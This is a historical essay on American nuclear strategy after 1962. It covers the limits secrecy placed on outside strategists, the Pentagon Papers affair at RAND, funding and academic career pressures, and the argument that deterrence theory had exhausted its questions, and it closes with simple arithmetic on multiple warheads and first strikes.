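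Wohlstetter criticized the strategists' own vocabulary. He said the concept of "escalation" added to the confusion because it made officials think of their choices as points on a single scale. Herman Kahn had published a book about such a scale in 1965. Wohlstetter's complaint applies to nuclear policy as well, because McNamara's analysts had turned the question of what would deter the Soviet Union into a question of how many warheads to buy.

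The answer was partly self-defence, since Wohlstetter had long argued that good systems analysis must question a policy's aims as well as its means. If he was right, the war was evidence that officials had ignored good analysis. A sceptic could reply that a method offers little protection if the people most likely to use it skip its most important step. The paper could not have done much to restore the field's public reputation, because it was a comment on someone else's conference paper and RAND kept it as an internal working document.

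### How much of the theory Vietnam tested

Betts defends the strategists more simply. Their theoretical breakthroughs of the 1950s and early 1960s concerned deterrence, nuclear strategy and escalation, and they had contributed little theory about revolutions or guerrilla war. Failure in Vietnam therefore did not show that Wohlstetter was wrong about vulnerable bombers, or that a second-strike force would fail to deter the Soviet Union.

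This is right about the second-strike force, but it works less well for Schelling's ideas on coercion, because he meant them to apply to limited wars as well as nuclear ones. Rosen's *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* traces the concepts that Americans still used for limited war to a small group of scholars in the mid-1950s, including Robert Osgood and Schelling. Vietnam was a limited war that went badly, and at the least it showed how hard it was to know in advance how much pain an enemy would accept. Nuclear threats have the same problem, although the answer may be easier to guess because a nuclear war would do so much more damage.

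Betts also concedes that the field had left itself open to the criticism. It had justified itself as useful, but it had focused mostly on the least likely kind of war and considered the most likely kind late. Even if nuclear deterrence was working, people could not see it working the way they could see the war in Vietnam.

By the 1970s, Betts says, economists had almost disappeared from the academic study of military affairs, and for a time nobody replaced them. He attributes the lack of interest to Vietnam, which had "poisoned the academic well", and to détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, which had made deterrence seem less urgent. The two came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst and former student of Schelling's, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war, which put RAND in an awkward position.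 Universities were also losing funding for research on military affairs.

Good students could still get into the field during the war, but some needed help. Jervis says his doctoral committee at Berkeley could not understand what he was doing. In early 1966 he sent his dissertation proposal to Schelling, whom he had never met, and Schelling arranged to support him at Harvard for two years. Jervis became a leading deterrence theorist of the next generation. By early 1971 Schelling was working mostly on segregation, so a student who wrote to him then would have found him occupied with a different subject.

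## How secrecy limited outside strategists

Most professors never had the access to classified information that Schelling gave up in 1970. They could argue about how nuclear weapons ought to be used without being able to read the plans for using them. Secrecy may have slowed the field by keeping facts from them, and it may have led them to theorise about a policy that the government was not following.

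### What outsiders could not see

The government classified its war plans, its intelligence on Soviet forces, and much of what it knew about how well its weapons would perform. To read a classified document, a person needed a security clearance, which is official permission to see secrets up to a certain level, and a job that required that particular document, a condition called "need to know". Officers, Pentagon civilians, RAND analysts and a few academic consultants could meet both conditions.

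Secrecy kept outside strategists from evaluating a dispute over Soviet missiles in the 1960s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have at most 700 long-range missiles by 1970, while Air Force intelligence expected more. In 1964 the CIA's director sent McNamara a classified report on the Air Force's dissent and asked him to keep it very private. McNamara said in 1965 that there was "no indication" that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one. A scholar writing about the arms race that year could quote him but could not weigh the Air Force's evidence against the CIA's. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,440 long-range missiles.

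The government also kept secret its estimates of what a nuclear war would do. The National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee produced annual studies of nuclear war from 1957 to 1963. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, called one of its briefings "an awesome experience", and it may have been after this briefing that Kennedy told him, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, says in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* that the government has never released any of the subcommittee's reports in full.

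### What they could work out anyway

Much of the early theory did not depend on secrets. Anyone could ask why an enemy would believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out, or how blocking an attack differs from punishing it. Betts points out that a few assumptions and variables seemed to explain a great deal. Outsiders also had some facts, because the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published unclassified figures on the world's armed forces and McNamara gave Congress his estimates of the damage American warheads would do.

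Reasoning of this kind could establish what a force needed to be able to do, but not whether the real force could do it. Anyone might have deduced that vulnerable bombers would tempt an enemy, but Albert Wohlstetter's team had the information to calculate how vulnerable they were. According to Chalmers Johnson's *Review of Alex Abella's Soldiers of Reason* (2008), the team found that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy up to 85 percent of the Strategic Air Command's bombers in Europe. The Air Force could ignore a general argument about vulnerability much more easily than a specific estimate like this.

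Outside strategists sometimes gained access to secret information after a disaster. Roberta Wohlstetter based her book on Pearl Harbor on 39 volumes of congressional hearings, and Klaus Knorr wrote about intelligence failures after taking part in the official review of the Cuban missile crisis. Betts thinks such work was possible because political pressure to explain a disaster had loosened the restrictions. No plan for nuclear war had been carried out, so no similar inquiry gave outsiders access to those plans.

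### The war plan and the public doctrine

The SIOP, the plan for nuclear war first drawn up in 1960, has been one of the most closely guarded secrets in American policy, as Burr (2004) notes in *The Creation of SIOP-62*. The first version was essentially one massive nuclear strike. According to the text of the briefing Kennedy received in September 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, the plan provided for "the optimum employment" of American nuclear forces against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", treating the Soviet Union and China as parts of one enemy.

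Officials estimated that the U.S. war plan would kill 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Those figures became public only about fifty years later. Daniel Ellsberg, then working at the Pentagon, had compiled his own estimate in 1961 that included deaths in the six months after an attack. It appears in the memoir he published more than forty years later. In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what the plan would do to Poland, and their chairman's answer was still secret in 2011.

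The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that the first SIOP appalled McNamara, and that top commanders and White House scientists objected to how destructive it was. Burr quotes a 1980 interview in which Admiral Roy Johnson, a former deputy director of the staff that chose the targets, complained that "the SAC people never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough." Johnson thought the Strategic Air Command wanted overkill because it justified more forces and a larger budget. Outside strategists were arguing at the same time about how much destruction was enough, and they could have used this evidence that senior officers disagreed about it too.

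McNamara's revised plan, adopted in 1962, aimed most weapons at Soviet forces and only 18 percent at cities and industry. When he announced the change in a speech that June, he left out the classified details that he had given NATO ministers a month earlier. From 1965 he talked instead about assured destruction, a public standard for the size of the force, but he never rewrote the plan's targets to match it.

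The 18 percent figure makes the revised plan sound more humane than it was, because it measures where the planners aimed the weapons, not how many people would die. A bomb aimed at an airfield can also destroy the city next to it. The National Security Archive says that the first plan revised under McNamara was still massively destructive. So a scholar who knew that the United States was aiming mainly at military targets would still have been wrong to conclude that most civilians would be spared.

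Outsiders who followed the speeches had good reason to think the United States had moved from targeting forces to targeting cities. This confused the debates of the 1970s. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, announced a strategy of "limited nuclear options", smaller strikes meant to end a war early. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls it an explicit return to counterforce, but the same article says the war plan had never adopted assured destruction, so the return was only in public statements. Critics opposed more accurate missiles because the Soviet Union might fear attacks on its forces. Their argument was serious, but many of them probably did not know that the existing plan already called for such attacks.

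Harold Brown, who became secretary of defense in 1977, had held senior Pentagon posts under McNamara. When the Carter administration announced its "countervailing strategy" in July 1980, with options to attack Soviet forces and leaders, people saw it as another change of doctrine. Brown later said it was "less of a departure from previous doctrine than is often claimed."

### How scholars found the gap

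Scholars began to find the gap around 1980. Betts cites Aaron Friedberg's history of American strategic doctrine, published in December 1980, an article by Desmond Ball in 1982, and David Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" in 1983, which covers 1945 to 1960. In 1987 Scott Sagan published the text of Kennedy's 1961 briefing in *International Security*. His book *Moving Targets* (1989) corrected laymen, who tended to believe that mutual assured destruction was the actual American strategy, and some experts, who had overreacted by claiming that nothing in the plans had ever changed.

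Sagan's correction of the experts fits other evidence. The National Security Archive says the plan began as a single strike and became a set of plans under the Kennedy administration's influence. A president in the late 1960s therefore had more choices than Kennedy in 1961, though counterforce remained part of the plan throughout.

Betts also points out that civilians had been mistaken about targeting partly because, where secrecy left gaps in their knowledge, they assumed that the military did roughly what theories of deterrence recommended. They could have been more cautious without losing anything, and General Nathan Twining, the Air Force's chief of staff, had said openly in 1954 that the service preferred to disarm an enemy.

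The government did not release substantial parts of its histories of the early SIOP until 2007, and agencies still withheld large portions of documents about later versions. Scholars who obtained one document sometimes could not get the papers that would explain it. In 1994 The American Prospect first published the record of a July 1961 National Security Council meeting. It presented the record as evidence that the military had been preparing for a pre-emptive strike, and said that some Air Force and CIA leaders thought a successful first strike might be possible in late 1963. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee seems to have briefed Kennedy at this meeting. If so, its full studies would help show whether it was describing an opportunity or only estimating the results of a hypothetical war, but the government has kept parts of them secret.

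### Whether the order would get through

Research on command and control damaged the theory more than research on targeting did. Command and control means the people and equipment that detect an attack, decide how to respond and pass orders to the forces. Theorists had usually judged the stability of the nuclear balance by how many weapons would survive a first strike. If both sides would have plenty left, neither could gain by attacking, and neither needed to hurry in a crisis.

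A missile in an intact silo is useful for retaliation only if someone able to give the order survives and the order reaches the crew. There are far fewer command posts and communication links than missiles, and many are easier to destroy. An enemy might therefore prevent most of the retaliation by attacking the command system, even if it could not destroy the missiles. Leaders who feared this would have a reason to fire as soon as they received a warning, or to let officers fire without further orders. Either choice makes an accidental war more likely. Two countries could therefore both have a second-strike force by the usual count and still be under pressure to shoot first.

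The same problem affects limited nuclear war. Schlesinger's smaller strikes were meant to end a war early. That would work only if leaders on both sides could still understand what was happening, communicate and stop their own forces. Ball raised the question of control in the title of a 1981 paper, *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* Schelling's idea of war as bargaining depends on much the same abilities, although he also thought the danger of losing control could deter an enemy.

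Betts calls Bruce Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) the definitive work on the subject. The news about the SIOP had shown that the government did not follow the theorists' advice. Blair's findings were more troubling for the theory, because they showed that the forces might not be stable even if the government had followed it.

Outsiders could see the problem without Blair's detail. John Steinbruner raised it in *World Politics* in 1976, several years before the main studies of the war plans appeared. Strategists had considered one part of it much earlier. Chalmers Johnson credits Wohlstetter with "fail-safe" procedures for recalling bombers after takeoff, a precaution against accidental war. Secrecy explains why no outsider could show how serious the weakness was, but it does not explain well why so few people asked about it in the 1960s.

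### The Pentagon Papers

The best-known breach of secrecy in these years exposed a history of American decisions in Vietnam, not nuclear war plans. McNamara commissioned the history in 1967, and it ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, more than half of them government documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* explains that Leslie Gelb and Morton Halperin, who supervised the study, marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive". They added "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to warn readers that the contents could be embarrassing.

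RAND received two copies of the Pentagon Papers rather casually. Testimony in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo* describes conversations in December 1968 or January 1969 among Pentagon officials who expected to leave soon and wondered which papers to have shipped out for them. Ellsberg had worked on the study, had returned to RAND, and was a close friend of its president, Henry Rowen. He photocopied the study in late 1969 and left RAND in 1970. *The New York Times* began publishing excerpts in June 1971.

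The government reacted quickly. The office responsible for contractors' security sent officers to collect the copies at RAND's offices in Santa Monica and Washington, according to *Document of the Month* (Williams 2019), a short official history. The Defense Department also announced that it was cancelling RAND's security clearance, which RAND could hardly have survived losing because most of its work was for the military.

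In *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand*, Minow says that when he had been chairman of RAND's board for only a few weeks, he went to see David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, and threatened to hold a press conference. He planned to say that the Pentagon had sent Ellsberg to RAND and had given him his clearance. Packard told him that President Nixon had directly ordered the cancellation of RAND's clearance, asked for a few days, and then restored it. This is one participant's account, given about forty years later. Its claim that the Pentagon sent Ellsberg to RAND is also doubtful, because Grimes (2015), in *Henry S. Rowen, 90, RAND Chief Who Quit in Pentagon Papers Case*, says that Rowen brought him back there.

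The security officials blamed RAND. According to Williams, they found that RAND had moved copies of the study to California without telling them and had never registered it there. Ellsberg had used it for 15 months with an old clearance and no need to know. They also thought that people at RAND probably knew what he was doing and let him. The officials were defending themselves against the charge of poor supervision, so this last suspicion needs better evidence than they seem to have had. Their claim that RAND never registered the study is more believable, since the testimony on how the copies left the Pentagon also suggests that people in this circle handled documents informally.

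Rowen announced his resignation in November 1971. Chalmers Johnson says he was forced out. According to Grimes, some military clients and trustees already disliked Rowen's emphasis on social policy, and the Pentagon Papers leak was "the final straw". The Hoover Institution's *Henry ‘Harry’ Rowen, Rand leader at time of Pentagon Papers, dies* reports that Rowen had been among those who wanted a record of the war, and that Ellsberg still regretted what the leak did to Rowen.

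The episode probably made officials less willing to share papers with outside analysts on the basis of friendship. It is hard to tell how much this hurt research on nuclear strategy. RAND regained its clearance within days, and Wohlstetter, Kahn and Brodie had all left RAND by 1971. RAND's records are not much help. Mai Elliott, whom RAND commissioned to write a history of its work on Vietnam, found that a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of the internal correspondence, according to *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010). She had no clearance, so she could not read the classified documents that survived.

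### Secrecy in the 1950s

War plans and intelligence were also secret in the 1950s, when theory flourished, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy caused the later slowdown. Nothing in the history of the SIOP suggests that the rules became much stricter around 1962, when new concepts became rare. The Pentagon Papers affair came nine years later, too late to have started the slowdown.

The change was in where people with clearances worked. Wohlstetter's team worked in secret, giving about 92 briefings to senior Air Force officers in late 1952 and 1953, but he could later publish his argument in *Foreign Affairs*, where readers could understand the idea even though they could not check his figures. Kahn also published a famous book while working at RAND. After 1961, Alain Enthoven and William Kaufmann had at least as much access as Wohlstetter had had, but they were writing for McNamara. The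 one book between 1963 and 1970 with a good claim to a new concept, Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, fits this pattern, since he advised the government but was still free to publish as a Harvard professor.

Robert Osgood and Glenn Snyder were exceptions who wrote important books from universities without relying on RAND's access to classified information. Younger professors in the mid-1960s had the same freedom and could read everything those two had published, yet they produced little comparable work for several years.

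The better explanation may be that the remaining questions needed more information. By 1962 strategists had worked out from simple assumptions why a retaliatory force must survive an attack and why a threat must be believable. It was much harder to deduce how many warheads would get through Soviet defences, whether a president's orders would reach a submarine, or what the existing war plan would do to Poland. Analysts with security clearances could study these questions, but mostly in documents that outsiders could not read. Outsiders had to guess or find another kind of evidence. Alexander George and Richard Smoke did roughly the latter when they studied past crises.

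Secrecy does not explain why the insiders produced so few new concepts. McNamara's analysts could get the data, and some of them must have known that the war plan, the SIOP, did not match what he was telling the public. Ellsberg knew in 1961 roughly how many people the SIOP would kill. Insiders had legal and career reasons not to publish such facts, but they could have used them in secret to ask whether deterrence worked as the theory claimed. The memoranda from McNamara's Pentagon that are now public are mostly about which weapons to buy.

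## Research money, universities and academic careers after the mid-1960s

A professor without a security clearance could still write about nuclear strategy if someone paid for the time. Before 1965 private foundations provided much of the money for university work, and the government provided some, occasionally in secret. Foundations increased their giving to international studies in the early 1960s, so a collapse in funding does not explain why so few younger professors followed Osgood and Snyder. Much of the foundation money, however, went to subjects other than strategy.

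### The first university centres

Three of the main university centres date from 1951. Princeton's moved there from Yale, whose president objected to research aimed at policy, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported the move. Betts credits the Princeton centre with works on deterrence by Kaufmann, Snyder and Kahn. Their books are three of the nine works that introduced new concepts into the debate between 1946 and 1962, although Kahn had done much of his thinking at RAND.

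Dwight Eisenhower sponsored Columbia's centre, now the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, while he was president of the university. The political scientist William Fox was its first director. The centre supported scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and Samuel Huntington, who studied the causes of war and how the government made defence policy.

The MIT Center for International Studies' *History* describes the centre as a direct result of the Cold War. The economist Max Millikan directed it from 1952 to 1969, and much of its work was on communist societies and the development of poorer countries. Some of its early money was secret. According to the Congressional Record, a senator complained after Kennedy's death that the MIT division behind a foreign aid study, apparently this centre, had begun with a CIA grant. He thought the study was good, but he and his colleagues had not known about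 the grant when they commissioned it.

The Social Science Research Council, a private body that organised committees of scholars, also supported the field. It depended so heavily on foundations that the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Creation and History of Social Science Research Council* calls it an "operating arm of the foundation world". In 1952 the council appointed a committee under Fox to encourage research on relations between civilians and the military. The committee found systematic research under way at only four places, apart from the Army's and Navy's own histories of the Second World War.

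SSRC's *The History of American Military Policy* announced the committee's first grants in 1954. The Carnegie Corporation provided the money, after the committee had recommended seeking $75,000. A grant let a scholar teach half time and do research half time for one to three years. The research had to concern American military policy between 1750 and 1939, excluding the Civil War, or European history relevant to that policy, so the grants could not support studies of the atomic bomb.

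The committee set these limits because historians had told it that nobody knew enough about earlier American military policy to write a general history. Critics later said that nuclear theorists knew too little history, so the gap was real. But funding shaped which questions scholars could ask even when the field was flourishing.

### Ford's millions

The Ford Foundation had more money and broader interests. In 1954 it paid for faculty committees at Harvard and four other universities to make recommendations. A sceptical article in the Harvard Crimson (1969) pointed out that only one of the Harvard committee's sixty pages of recommendations dealt with a possible centre for international affairs. McGeorge Bundy, Harvard's dean, took up the idea two years after the committee's recommendations. The committee had suggested subjects such as "Cultural Differences and International Understanding",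 which had little to do with nuclear strategy, but Henry Kissinger worked at the new centre after publishing his book on nuclear weapons.

In 1964 the Ford Foundation gave Harvard $12.5 million for international studies, the largest single gift in the university's history according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's International Affairs Center*. Milbauer reports in *Columbia Obtains Slightly Smaller Grant from Ford* that the foundation announced a $10.9 million grant to Columbia at the same time.

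| Purpose | Harvard | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| New building | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Endowed chairs | $4.5 million (nine chairs) | $2.5 million (five chairs) |
| Research | $5.5 million | $5.9 million |
| Total | $12.5 million | $10.9 million |

Harvard's research money alone was more than seventy times what the Social Science Research Council's committee had sought ten years earlier. It arrived about two years after new nuclear concepts became rare, so a general shortage of foundation money cannot have caused the slowdown.

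However, little of the new money was specifically for strategy. Columbia's grant also supported programmes in law, education and journalism, and institutes for the study of Western Europe and Latin America. At Harvard's centre, The Harvard Crimson reported a growing interest in economic development, which had been absent in the early days. The economist Edward Mason and the Ford Foundation had set up an office to advise Pakistan's government, and another followed in Iran. The service that ran these offices became a semi-independent part of the centre. Development work therefore gave Harvard economists interested in public policy an attractive alternative to deterrence in the mid-1960s.

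### Project Camelot and the Mansfield Amendment

The Pentagon also paid for social science, and in 1965 one of its projects caused a scandal. The Army had asked a research office at American University in Washington to plan Project Camelot, a study of what causes internal wars and how governments can prevent them. The planners expected it to cost $4 million to $6 million over three or four years. A consultant approached scholars in Chile without making clear that the Army was paying. The Chilean press and politicians found out and attacked the project as American interference. McNamara cancelled it in July, before the main research had begun, and President Johnson ordered the State Department to review government-funded social research abroad.

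Project Camelot and the Vietnam War gave social scientists reasons to distrust Pentagon money at about the same time. But Camelot probably did more harm to research on guerrilla war and foreign societies than to nuclear theory, because its subject was revolution and the university theorists of deterrence had depended more on foundations than on the Army.

In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader, sponsored the restriction as an amendment to the military spending authorisation for the 1970 fiscal year. It was meant to get the military out of basic research that civilian agencies could support. Congress loosened the wording the following year, but the amendment made Pentagon officials more cautious about what they funded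 at universities.

Under the Mansfield Amendment, a study of whether missiles could survive an attack would have been easy to justify, but a study of why leaders believe threats might have been harder. The latter was closer to the theory the field had stopped producing. The amendment may therefore have made it harder for new theory to recover in the 1970s, but it came about seven years too late to explain why new theory slowed.

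### Arms control centres

Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966, after serving Kennedy and Johnson as national security adviser. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament, worried that the first generation of arms control experts would retire without successors. In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control, including $3 million for Harvard and $400,000 over five years for Cornell. MIT and Stanford received grants at about the same time, and Walt also lists the University of California, Los Angeles, among the centres that Ford helped to establish.

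Bundy made the programme a personal priority and bypassed much of the foundation's usual procedure. In its annual report for 1973, Ford gave the purpose as training experts and "replenishment of the intellectual capital of fundamental concepts and doctrines in the field". This is evidence that people close to the subject already thought the field was short of basic ideas, although a foundation announcing a grant has a reason to say that the grant is needed.

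The centres produced more specialists than fundamental concepts. Betts says they concentrated on arms control, and he judges most of the decade's work on that subject to be technical and ahistorical. One likely reason is that Ford was paying for arms control research when negotiators had to decide which weapons to limit and how to check that the other side was complying. Another is that several senior people in the field were chemists. Doty led Harvard's centre, Franklin Long had founded Cornell's programme in 1970, and MIT's political science department appointed George Rathjens. Scientists like these could answer questions about missiles and radars that most historians could not, and their students probably did more technical than historical work.

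The grants did build up the field. Harvard's centre supported 11 fellows in its first year and 21 research fellows in its second, and more than 400 passed through it over the next 25 years. It also became the home of the journal *International Security*. Walt thinks that such university programmes let scholars work without official pressure and helped younger ones finish their training and meet each other.

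Much larger sums arrived in the 1980s, when the revival was already under way. The MacArthur Foundation allocated $65 million to research on peace and security between 1984 and 1992, and supported more than 350 graduate students and 140 faculty members between 1985 and 1988. Betts says it favoured nonmilitary subjects, so its money did less for the study of strategy than the total suggests.

### Détente and the fall in demand

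Betts thinks universities regard the study of strategy as unavoidable when a great war looks possible, but are less willing to make room for it as the danger recedes. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements limiting missile defences and offensive missiles in the early 1970s, officials and students had less reason to worry about a surprise attack, and theorists with new ideas about one had a smaller audience.

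According to Walt, the declining economic position of the United States also drew scholars toward trade and money. Some of them argued that states and military force mattered less than strategists had assumed. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a well-known case for studying economic ties in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), but Nye himself turned to security within a few years. Able scholars evidently moved toward whatever seemed important at the time, which in the mid-1970s was often economics.

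Betts says that political science departments lost interest in strategy during détente, then "scrambled" to hire specialists when the Cold War revived. This is good evidence that international tension affected the number of university jobs too, and so the number of people writing about strategy.

Demand for writing on nuclear strategy seems to explain the amount produced better than its originality. Détente, as usually dated, began several years after new concepts became rare, although American-Soviet relations had already improved somewhat after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The most inventive years, from about 1956 to 1962, were also the years of Sputnik and of crises over Berlin and Cuba, so less fear may have meant less invention. But many people were still taking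 part in the public debate in 1966, and renewed fear in the 1980s did not produce new basic concepts at the old rate.

### Method and relevance

Michael Desch puts much of the blame on the universities. In *Cult of the Irrelevant*, his 2019 book on social science and national security, he argues that scholars work on practical problems in wartime and drift away from them in peacetime. He also argues that disciplines such as political science reward sophisticated methods more than work on the untidy problems that officials face. His chapter *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* applies the argument to nuclear strategy. In his view, the strategists got stuck because they cared more about logical rigour and advanced techniques than about concrete policy problems.

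Another of Desch's chapters, *The "Renaissance of Security" Languished until the Owl of Minerva Flew*, continues the story after Vietnam. Political science kept modelling itself on the natural sciences, and Desch thinks this professionalism widened the gap with policymakers as much as ideology did. According to Jessica Blankshain's review for The Strategy Bridge, he doubts that the war caused the gap because professors had "long been to the left of the public politically". That doesn't settle the matter, because left-wing professors could still have worked with the government until it fought a war they hated.

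A young political scientist wins a permanent post by persuading other specialists, mainly through articles that those specialists review. Reviewers can check a proof or a statistical test more easily than they can judge advice on whether to build a missile, so a prudent author would plausibly choose questions that suit those methods. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Desch's book, Galen Jackson, a political scientist at Williams College, repeats a former *American Political Science Review* editor's complaint that the journal's peer review favoured papers acceptable to "a narrow range of specialists" over papers of broad interest.

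But this pressure existed before the slowdown. Jackson also recalls that Bernard Brodie's department at Dartmouth told him in the 1940s that his work was not political science. Brodie did his most influential work after that. Formal methods were not always an obstacle either, since Schelling had applied game theory to the practical problem of extended deterrence.

Desch's argument is stronger when combined with the decline of RAND's special position. In the 1950s a strategist whom university departments did not want could go to RAND instead. By the 1970s most new theorists were working in universities. Disciplinary standards could have more effect without becoming much stricter, because fewer good strategists could avoid them.

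### Desch's critics

Two other contributors to the same roundtable doubted that academics had become irrelevant. Bridget Coggins, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected that Desch judges the present by a survey of the whole profession but the past by the careers of a few famous people. She argued that a fair test would compare the most influential scholars of each period, and she listed several recent ones who had shaped policy, including Condoleezza Rice and Stephen Krasner.

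Coggins also questioned whom Desch counted as an academic. Desch calls Albert Wohlstetter an academic strategist, but Wohlstetter never finished a doctorate and, she says, was not an academic until the University of Chicago hired him in 1964. This is a serious problem for using Desch's argument to explain the end of the golden age. If some of the period's leading figures did their best work outside universities, changes in university standards could not have stopped them.

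Desch's main measure of relevance is the proportion of journal articles that recommend a policy. Coggins accepted that this proportion has fallen but thought Desch had misread the reason. In her view, scholars now tend to study one small part of a problem and hesitate to draw conclusions beyond their evidence. She would rather officials read careful work that makes no recommendation than return to the confident advice of Kissinger's day.

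Peter Dombrowski of the Naval War College criticized Desch's choice of cases. Desch's two detailed examples are Schelling and Walt Rostow, an economist who became Johnson's national security adviser, and both had enormous influence. Dombrowski considered them equally relevant but thought Schelling was much more rigorous. Neither case shows that rigour reduces a scholar's influence, and Desch does not convincingly trace their failures to their methods. Dombrowski suspected that officials mostly want research that supports what they already plan to do, which is close to Kuklick's view of the nuclear strategists.

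Blankshain also doubted that there was a long-term trend. She was not convinced, for instance, that political scientists are less involved in policy now than they were in the 1920s. She asked who would want research that is relevant but wrong, which is a fair question for a field that had recently given advice on Vietnam.

The critics are more convincing about influence. Their objections are weaker against the narrower claim that university careers discouraged a certain kind of work. Jackson, who thinks the problem is real, says people have repeatedly told him that he is a historian and not a political scientist.

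### Why the economists left

Economists had contributed as much as anyone to nuclear theory, but Betts says they did so as consultants or by moving to RAND or Washington, and did not establish strategy as a field within economics. Economics departments therefore had no posts in the subject to fill when someone left. When Enthoven took up health care and Schelling took up segregation, they could still use their skills as economists and be understood by other economists. Students who wanted to replace them in nuclear strategy would have had to explain to an economics department why it should hire them.

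Schelling identified the underlying problem in 1960, when he wrote that the military services, unlike almost any other large profession, had "no identifiable academic counterpart". Law has law schools and medicine has medical schools, but American universities had no department of strategy or military science in the arts and sciences. Political science became the main home for the subject, partly because it was willing to hire people trained in other fields. Chicago's department hired Wohlstetter, a logician, and Berkeley's later hired Robert Powell, an economist. Betts found it hard to imagine a mathematics, chemistry or economics department hiring a political scientist.

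Jobs were scarce even in political science. Betts wrote in 1997 that few departments had room for more than one expert on military affairs and that some had none, and things were probably no better in 1970. Hardly anyone taught students about weapons and military operations, so they had to learn mostly on their own. It was also hard to publish. Before 1976, scholarly articles on security appeared mainly in three journals, which gave much of their space to other topics. *Foreign Affairs* reached more readers but was more likely to print undocumented opinion than research. Walt thinks the lack of suitable journals held back younger scholars. Work for a consulting firm or the Pentagon brought quicker rewards, but it was often secret and did little for an academic reputation.

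Most of these obstacles already existed in 1955, when the field had no specialist journal and very few university posts. But it also had no established authorities, which Walt says allowed people from very different backgrounds to enter. A newcomer in the 1950s could become a leading figure with one good study. By the late 1960s the usual way in was a doctorate in political science, which Jervis, Allison and Steinbruner all earned. Their best-known early work was about weapons but also about perception and bureaucracy, subjects that fit within political science.

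## Whether the theory had simply run out of new ideas

Jervis, Allison and Steinbruner may have studied perception and bureaucracy because political science departments rewarded such work. But a newcomer in the late 1960s might have chosen those subjects anyway if little remained to be learned from the older questions about deterrence. According to this exhaustion explanation, new theory slowed because strategists had answered the questions available to them, or because they could not answer the remaining ones with their methods.

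### Answered or unanswerable

The theory of deterrence assumed little more than that two governments have nuclear weapons, that each wants to avoid destruction, and that each acts on its estimate of what the other will do. The need for a second-strike force, the need for believable threats and the case for arms control all follow from these assumptions. A theory this simple has only so many important consequences, and a few dozen clever people working on it for ten years might well find most of them, leaving few for later theorists to discover. By the 1960s, Betts says, theorists had highly developed ideas about how to arrange nuclear forces so that each side would reliably deter the other.

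Walt argues that by the mid-1960s scholars understood the central questions well, even if they had not fully resolved them, and that the remaining issues "seemed beyond resolution within the existing theoretical framework". On these issues he cites Marc Trachtenberg's history, *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*. His example is that the United States arguably needed to be able to strike first to protect its allies, but that ability made war more likely. People could go on debating particular weapons, but in Walt's view the theory could advance further only with new concepts or better analytical tools.

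Desch also thinks the strategists reached a dead end, but he blames their preference for rigour. Walt's argument would hold even if they had all cared only about policy.

If the strategists had answered their questions, the slowdown was a sign of success, and more money would not have changed it much. If they were stuck, a different method might have helped them produce new ideas.

The belief that the main questions are closed has lasted. According to *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on nuclear weapons and American grand strategy, the most influential school in security studies treats the effect of nuclear weapons on international politics as largely "a settled question". The essay adds that academics still disagree about nuclear issues, but that much of the debate is about peripheral matters. This could be because the field has answered its main questions or because it has stopped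 asking them.

### Why the sums kept giving the same answer

Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the basis for his later article, argues that people thought deterrence was easy partly because they saw the technological race as a problem of matching the other side's striking forces. Deterrence depends on how much of a force would survive an attack, and this idea settled many questions.

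Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If one side fires all its missiles at the other's, it destroys about 500. The attacker then has no missiles left, while the other side still has about 500.

If each missile carries only one warhead and some warheads fail, an attack uses up more missiles than it destroys, however many each side has. Even if each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, an attacker would use 1,000 missiles to destroy 900. A theorist who understood this in 1960 had no reason to reach a different conclusion in 1965 just because both countries had built more missiles.

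Now suppose each missile carries three warheads and the attacker aims three at each target. The chance that a missile survives all three is one-half times one-half times one-half, or one in eight, so 125 of the 1,000 survive. The attacker could instead aim one warhead at each target, using 334 missiles to destroy 500. It would then have 666 missiles left to the victim's 500. A first strike can now leave the attacker ahead, which was impossible when each missile had one warhead.

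Better accuracy has a similar effect, as the numbers of survivors show:

| Warheads aimed at each of 1,000 missiles | Survivors if each warhead has a 50% chance | Survivors if each warhead has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |

These figures assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. In a real attack, the first explosion might wreck the next warhead on its way in, or a single fault in the guidance system might make all of them miss.

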